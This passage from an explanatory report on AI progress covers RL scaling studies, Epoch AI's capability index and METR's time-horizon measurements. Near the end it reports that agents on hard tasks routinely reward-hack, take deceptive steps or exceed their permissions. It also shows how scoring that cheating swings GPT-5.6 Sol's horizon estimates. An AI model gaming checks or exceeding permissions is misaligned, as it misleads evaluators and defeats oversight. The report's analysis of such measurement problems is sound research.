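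Yue and colleagues also found that, on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses explain little of this result. When the researchers read the working behind the base model's right answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it had solved.

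Unlike the RL-trained models, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its own base model at every number of attempts, probably because it learned methods from DeepSeek-R1 that the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL would eventually have the same effect.

#### The case for new abilities

Supporters of longer training cite a project called ProRL. Khatri and colleagues report that it trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, for 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). The project found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, and the model rivalled larger ones on some tests.

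Another reply is that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a problem the model solves once in eight attempts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can narrow the range of methods the model tries, which may make it less successful on other problems.

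To see whether this was happening, they followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems that had been solvable were no longer solved, so the overall score fell. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the average one-attempt score on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

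In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but the researchers used a rule that makes every failed answer less probable. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's level. This is better evidence for new abilities than the tracking experiment, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result.

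The gains were modest, though. A refined version of the method roughly matched the base model's pass@256 on three tests and clearly beat it only on AIME 2025, by 63.3% to 53.3%, or three problems out of 30. It was also less accurate than GRPO when each had one attempt per problem. All the experiments used models of about 7 billion weights and a single set of training problems.

"Unsolvable" is also a loose term here. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average would still fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Some abilities that seem new may therefore be ones the model already had but rarely showed until training made them more common.

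#### How the two sides fit together

Several later studies find that short RL mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right after it. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of RL came from better-formatted answers, although longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

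*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled what models knew before RL began. The researchers trained some models to reason only forwards from the given facts, some only backwards from the goal, and some in both ways. With RL on harder problems, the forward-only models plateaued at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models that knew both methods did better because RL could strengthen whichever one suited the problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and likewise concluded that RL changed which answers the models gave but left their representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

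By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build complex abilities by improving the simple skills they depend on. In the earlier ten-step example, raising accuracy on each step from 50% to 90% raised the chance of a fully correct answer from 0.1% to 35%. If RL produced that improvement, a researcher who gave the base model 5,000 attempts would almost certainly see it succeed, and might conclude that RL had added nothing new. On a twenty-step problem, the same improvement raises the chance from about one in a million to 12%. The base model would probably fail all 5,000 attempts, so the researcher might call the ability new.

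The improvement in each step is identical in both cases, so much of the dispute is about where to draw the line between very rare success and impossibility. For long tasks this difference matters little in practice, because nobody will run a million attempts and check them all.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect of RL depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. RL makes success more reliable on tasks the model often solves, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability. This fits how GRPO works, since it needs at least one success in a group of attempts before it can reinforce anything. Repeated practice can extend what the model can do, but it cannot easily teach a solution that the model never finds.

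### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with RL compute. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion weights and about 53,000 maths problems, of which they kept back 1,000 for testing. For a fixed model and set of training problems, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of test attempts that the model gets right, R₀ is the starting value of R, and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling that R approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

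The table uses the formula with a ceiling of 65%, which is close to the ceiling in their largest run. The starting value of 25%, the midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 1 are invented.

| GPU-hours of RL | Correct answers | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 33% | – |
| 5,000 | 45% | 12 points |
| 20,000 | 57% | 12 points |
| 80,000 | 63% | 6 points |
| 320,000 | 64% | 2 points |

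Someone who had seen only the first three rows might expect 12 more points from every fourfold increase.

The curve predicted their largest run well. When they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and after 100,000 GPU-hours the score was levelling off near 65%. A power law, the type of curve that describes pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data.

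Each ceiling applies to one combination of model, data and method, and developers can raise it. In one comparison, calculating part of the model's output with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it. A much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other changes to the method helped the model reach its ceiling sooner but did not raise it much. Some methods broke down before reaching their ceiling, including the researchers' starting method, which became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

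The exact shape of the curve is less certain in smaller experiments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau appears only late in training, at a stage most research projects lack the compute to reach. Before then, a simpler rule fits equally well: multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Both formulas forecast maths results reliably up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for programming and planning. That range is small when developers increase RL compute tenfold from one model to the next.

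These results count against the simple version of the popular claim that AI capabilities rise steadily as systems learn from their mistakes. A model that keeps practising the same problems improves quickly, then slowly, and then hardly at all, even though it still makes mistakes and receives grades. Further progress needs a better base model, a better method or new problems.

### Whether the boost from RL is temporary

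RL may also be an inefficient use of compute once the early gains are over. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare RL with inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model only about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

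RL and longer answers are not simple substitutes, because RL helps a model make good use of a long answer. A developer pays for RL once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord concludes that most future gains from this approach will require models to generate far more text per answer, making them more expensive to run.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. The lack of data is a good reason to treat the figure of 10,000 as a rough estimate. Falling costs weaken Ord's conclusion about costs, but they do not make each additional tenfold increase in RL more productive.

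Ord argues that developers could scale up RL so quickly only because they began from a very low base. As a starting point, Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

The table shows what happens to the total if a developer starts with DeepSeek's proportions, keeps pretraining the same and multiplies RL.

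| RL compute | RL as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0375 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.75 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 37.5 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 375 | 362 |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds about a third to total training compute. The second makes the total 3.5 times larger, the third about 8 times and the fourth nearly 10 times. A developer can raise RL from a small share of the total to a large one with little extra total compute, but only once. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

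Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Suppose a developer had been raising RL compute a hundredfold a year, and each tenfold increase added the same number of points to a score. When growth slowed to fivefold a year, the yearly gain from extra RL compute would fall by about 65%, or by more if the model were also approaching its ceiling.

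This arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the contribution of RL compute. The model keeps its gains, and better methods, larger base models and new kinds of practice problems could make up for some or all of the slowdown. The timing is also uncertain, because DeepSeek's 3.75% describes one model and most companies do not publish their figures. Frontier scores began to rise faster in 2024. If the rapid growth of RL was the main cause, that extra speed should fade as RL takes up a large share of training compute.

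## Capability scores of released models over time

The scores of released models can show whether the speed-up of 2024 has lasted. They provide evidence on whether frontier capability rises at a steady pace (statement A), but much less on why it rises.

### Why a single benchmark misleads

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Scores on a hard new benchmark usually stay near zero at first, then climb steeply, then flatten as the leading models get almost everything right. Researchers call that last stage saturation, and a saturated benchmark can't be used to tell which leading model is better. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

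FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult maths problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared it saturated, after a score of 98% that OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new flagship model. The software company Vellum reproduces the more exact figures from OpenAI's results:

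| Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

Scores on this test rose very quickly for 14 months, but they will level off because only 2.4 points are left to gain. That plateau will not be evidence that AI progress has stopped.

The first and last scores also come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the official answer is wrong, so corrections can raise scores without any change in the models. This probably explains little of the increase, because removing seven unsolved problems from a set of 50 would raise a score of 5% only to about 6%.

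### How the index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gets round saturation by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method, in a project that Google DeepMind funded and helped to carry out. They assume that a single number can describe each model's ability, much as a rating describes a chess player. Each benchmark has two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is then:

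score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ability. On multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score expected from guessing.

In an invented example, a company releases a model every six months, each with a capability score five points higher than the last. Benchmark A has a difficulty of 137.5 and benchmark B has a difficulty of 152.5. Both have a slope of 0.5.

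| Month | Ability | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 2% | 0% |
| 6 | 135 | 22% | 0% |
| 12 | 140 | 78% | 0% |
| 18 | 145 | 98% | 2% |
| 24 | 150 | 100% | 22% |
| 30 | 155 | 100% | 78% |
| 36 | 160 | 100% | 98% |

Ability rises at the same rate throughout, but scores on A rise by about 55 points between months 6 and 12, and scores on B rise by about the same amount between months 24 and 30. A newspaper could report this as two breakthroughs with a year of stagnation between them.

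In practice, the abilities in the second column are unknown, so Epoch AI's software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores. Ho and colleagues did this with around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Not every model has to be run on every test, because models run on both A and B link the two.

Those links can be weak. In the example, the model at month 18 connects the benchmarks, but it scores near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. If it scored 99% on A instead of 98%, the ability estimated from that benchmark alone would be 1.4 points higher. A change from 50% to 51% would raise the estimate by less than 0.1 points. A real index therefore needs plenty of models with middling scores on neighbouring benchmarks.

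In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at a medium setting had an index score of 142. It got 78% on a set of practice competition problems and 19% on a private FrontierMath set, so both results help to place it on the index.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. New results can shift a model's score by a few tenths from one edition to the next, because the software refits all the data together each time.

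### The break in 2024

To see whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI calculated index scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them had the highest score to date when they came out. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to these 17 scores, then fitted two connected lines, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where they met. The two lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024.

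| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits on two standard measures that penalise extra flexibility. The two-line fit scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the frontier data 2,000 times, the two-line fit scored better on one measure in 90% of the samples and on the other in about 80%. This is good evidence that improvement sped up, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

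Epoch AI connects the speed-up with the growing use of RL and with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the whole interval for the break had ended. The mismatch may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. The best score jumped from about 132 to 136 that day, and because the fitted line can't jump, it has to steepen before then.

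Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration, because non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. In a later edition of Epoch AI's data, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, ending with GPT-4.5.

Part of the contrast comes from GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, it led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. One exceptionally strong model followed by about a year without a new leader makes the early period look slower than it would if the same progress had come in smaller steps.

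### Testing the curves on later models

A curve that fits past scores well may still predict later ones badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the scores of earlier models, predicted the scores of later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used errors in predictions up to six months ahead.

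The slowest candidate was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, which allowed a jump between them. The others could bend upwards, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI applied all eight to four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| Time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Length of tasks that models complete | Yes |
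| Combined maths index | Several maths benchmarks, including FrontierMath | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | No |

The time-horizon result is the most striking of the four. A straight line on a logarithmic scale already means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, so acceleration means that the doubling time has shortened.

On the three measures that accelerated, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the data available in April 2026 were not enough to tell whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

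Epoch AI also checked whether a growing number of releases was creating the effect, since splitting one improvement into five releases can add points to a chart without any extra progress. The conclusions held when it counted only the main numbered models, and also when it filled in daily values between records.

Scores on WeirdML V2 followed a single straight line. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on working under such limits. Alternatively, there may be a real break that could be hard to detect because the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

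The three measures that show acceleration rely heavily on programming and maths, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### Whether the rate has been steady since

The evidence since 2024 suggests that scores have risen steadily at the new rate. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release, and found that scores rose 14 points a year. The line for other models, which ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rose 6 points a year.

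The table compares some of the record-setting models with that line. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra after making the fit, so the last column is a true forecast for Astra.

| Released | Model | Index score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
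| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 165.3 |

The record score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Including Astra's score raises the rate since GPT-5 to about 16, which is slightly faster but well within the scatter around the trend line.

Progress is much less steady over a few months. After o1, the record rose by only two points in more than three months. In the summer of 2026, no model beat Claude Fable 5 for almost three months, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came within about a point and a half. By the end of August, the line had reached 165.0, while the record was still 162.5. An observer could have taken this for a slowdown just before Astra set a new record.

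The index could serve as a warning that progress is accelerating. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of improvement within two to three months. However, their simulations had a single abrupt change in pace, and they note that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon followed in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 came next, on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's line reaches 168.0 on 12 November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record. Astra already stands at 167, so a new record can hardly fall below that interval, and a slowdown would instead show up as a long stretch without a record.

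Other tests suggest that the models were still improving, by very uneven amounts. On a separate composite index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the new model first of 74, with 65 points. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these results for individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
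|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 65.5% | 61.2% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 41.4% | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| RoboDojo (control of a simulated robot) | 29.8% | – | 64.9% |

Fable 5.2 appears slightly better than Astra at programming and far better at robotics, but it does not lead on business tasks. These gaps do not convert directly into index points, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how steeply scores rise with capability.

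Safety rules make the newest scores harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests, and evaluators can then let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. The resulting score reflects what a customer gets, but may understate what the newer model could do.

The speed-up in the index shows no sign of fading so far, as it would if rapid growth in RL compute had been the main cause and was now running out. RL may still have had room to grow, or other improvements may have replaced it. Ho and colleagues combined their ability scores with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. That estimate combines all software improvements, so it can't isolate the effect of learning from graded attempts.

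### Whether every point is the same size

A claim about how fast AI is improving needs a unit that stays the same size across the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI has such a unit.

The index's unit depends on the assumed S-curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 14.6 percentage points and GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5 by 9.8, but after conversion through the curve, the second gap is nearly 1.8 times the first. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores equally well and give a different ratio.

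Epoch AI says the scale is linear in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. When it launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months. The data do not show whether index points or the time horizon is the better measure of ability.

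Lewis accepts that a different curve would mostly change the fine detail. Index scores are so evenly spread that replacing them with the models' ranks gives a similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. This supports the order of the models more than the speed of improvement, so it is much safer to conclude that models kept getting better after 2024 than that they did so 1.85 times as fast.

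### Whether the tests moved with the models

Researchers design benchmarks to separate current models from those they expect soon, because a test that every model fails or passes is of little use to them. Benchmarks therefore change along with the capabilities they measure, and Lewis thinks this could have produced the break of 2024.

Many new benchmarks appeared around that time, mostly in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He suggests that the index may have shifted towards these strengths, in which case the new models' scores would rise faster even if their abilities across a fixed mix of tasks did not.

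The index allows benchmarks to have different slopes, so a steeper benchmark does not automatically inflate ability scores. But separating changes in the tests from changes in the models requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same basic curve, only shifted or stretched. If that assumption is relaxed far enough, the scores can be used to rank models but not to measure how much better one is than another.

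Epoch AI's evidence that the time horizon and the maths index also sped up seems to count against Lewis's explanation. Lewis answers that both measures combine older, easier tasks with newer, harder ones and may have the same fault. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark, showed no break in its trend. That fits his explanation, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation about training equally well, and Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive.

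A better test would give old and new models the same set of tasks, fixed in advance and broad enough to tell all the models apart. Few benchmarks cover that range, which is why Epoch AI had to combine them.

### Training towards the tests, and leaked questions

Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they can train on similar tasks, which may raise scores more than general ability. They can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI says it may overestimate some models for this reason, and sees some evidence that developers of openly available models train towards benchmarks more aggressively. It runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

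If a test question and its answer are on a public web page, the page may end up in the pretraining text, and the model may recall the answer without being able to solve the problem. Keeping questions private reduces this risk, but a developer can still train on similar problems.

Both practices can inflate models' scores, but progress would look faster only if the inflation grew over time. Adding five points to every model's score would raise the trend line without changing its slope. The inflation could have grown after 2024, when developers put much more effort into RL on checkable problems. But training on maths problems also teaches real maths, so part of what looks like inflation in a general index may be real skill in a narrow area.

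### Thin early data

The estimated speed of improvement before 2024 is based on few models and few tests. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023 but relaxed its rules to include them in the breakpoint analysis. The 90% interval for the score of Gopher, from December 2021, runs from 82 to 110 points. The interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, and this 18-point range is larger than the gain from GPT-4 to o1. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, is about 7 points wide.

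The index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. Lewis points out that this is little data by the standards of human testing, where thousands of people may answer each of hundreds of questions.

Epoch AI reports that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. Its September 2026 analysis starts with GPT-4 and still finds reasoning models improving more than twice as fast as other models. This comparison avoids the weakest data, but the trend line for the other models is based on only ten of them. The first is GPT-4, which makes the line flatter because its score was unusually high for its date.

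## The length of tasks that models can complete

Index points are hard to relate to real work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, instead tracks models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. Its chart of time horizons may be the most widely shared evidence about the pace of AI progress.

### How METR measures a time horizon

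METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new results, describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a few very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would.
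2. METR connects the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and runs the resulting agent six times on each task.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them where necessary.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

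The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

The curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. Those two points give a k of about 0.58, and the formula then fills in the rest:

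| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

Doubling the length of a task near the middle of the curve lowers the chance of success by only about 10 percentage points, so a model that did 10 points better on such tasks would have roughly twice the time horizon. Small errors in measured success therefore cause large errors in the estimated horizon.

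### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and tested 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these results for some of them:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
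| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The next table gives rounded figures from after the correction. All but the last come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

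| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

METR does not test every model. In August 2026 its page still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

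### How the doubling time depends on the starting date

In the January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 5.3, or 2.4 doublings. Anthropic released the two models 273 days apart, so each doubling took about 113 days.

This figure is imprecise. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time would be 130 days. Across the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon, the doubling time ranges from 76 to 182 days.

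Using more models reduces the noise, but then the result depends on where the series starts. METR calculated the doubling time for three starting dates, on both sets of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Yearly growth at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
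| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimated doubling time falls by more than half across the rows, which suggests that growth sped up. METR's early comparison of curves found that a constant doubling time fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but it used models released up to March 2025, so it missed most of the faster period. Epoch AI's later comparison included that period and favoured acceleration.

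The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The larger set lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Multiplying the human time for a task by ten also does not always increase its difficulty for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

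This could explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, which is inside the easy stretch. The horizon doubled roughly every 80 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 60 minutes. It then doubled every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, entirely beyond the easy stretch. The 89-day doubling time for the trend starting in 2024 includes the fast growth through the easy stretch, so it is probably too short to describe growth at longer lengths. Even so, doubling every 113 days is much faster than doubling every 196 days.

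*METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a large share of computing budgets. Ord's reasoning is the same. Time horizons would be a good measure of such a slowdown if METR could still measure them precisely.

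#### Errors in the human times

The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain, because some tasks have only a few successful attempts and METR relies on estimates for others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

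The two findings are consistent because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If horizons of 60 and 320 minutes were really 138 and 736 minutes, they would still be 2.4 doublings apart.

An error that grows with task length would distort the measured growth rate. If METR's strongest people worked on the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

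### Where the tasks run out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. By early 2026 it had too few of the harder tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated". Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

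Claude Opus 4.6 shows this effect. Its horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign of sudden acceleration. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from no better than GPT-5.2 to about eleven times as good. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

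When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also noted there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The last point on the line is therefore a lower bound and can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published the results in June 2026. By then reward hacking was a problem as well as the shortage of long tasks. An agent can sometimes pass a task this way, for example by finding the scoring program and producing whatever output satisfies it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive steps or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it.

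If an agent cheats during a run, an evaluator can score the run as a failure, score it as a success or leave it out. Scoring it as a failure assumes the agent could not have completed the task honestly, and scoring it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving it out discards evidence mainly from the hardest tasks, where METR has the least evidence.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, cheats three times and fails four times. With the slope of Opus 4.5's curve, the three ways of scoring give:

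| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 30% | 5 hours |
| Leave out | 43% | 12 hours |
| Count as success | 60% | 40 hours |

METR's estimate of the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol can complete was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

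The lowest figure implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than Claude Opus 4.6 had been in February, while the highest implies that the frontier had risen more than twentyfold in under five months. A measurement this uncertain cannot support any claim about the pace of progress in the first half of 2026.

### What 50% success means for reliability

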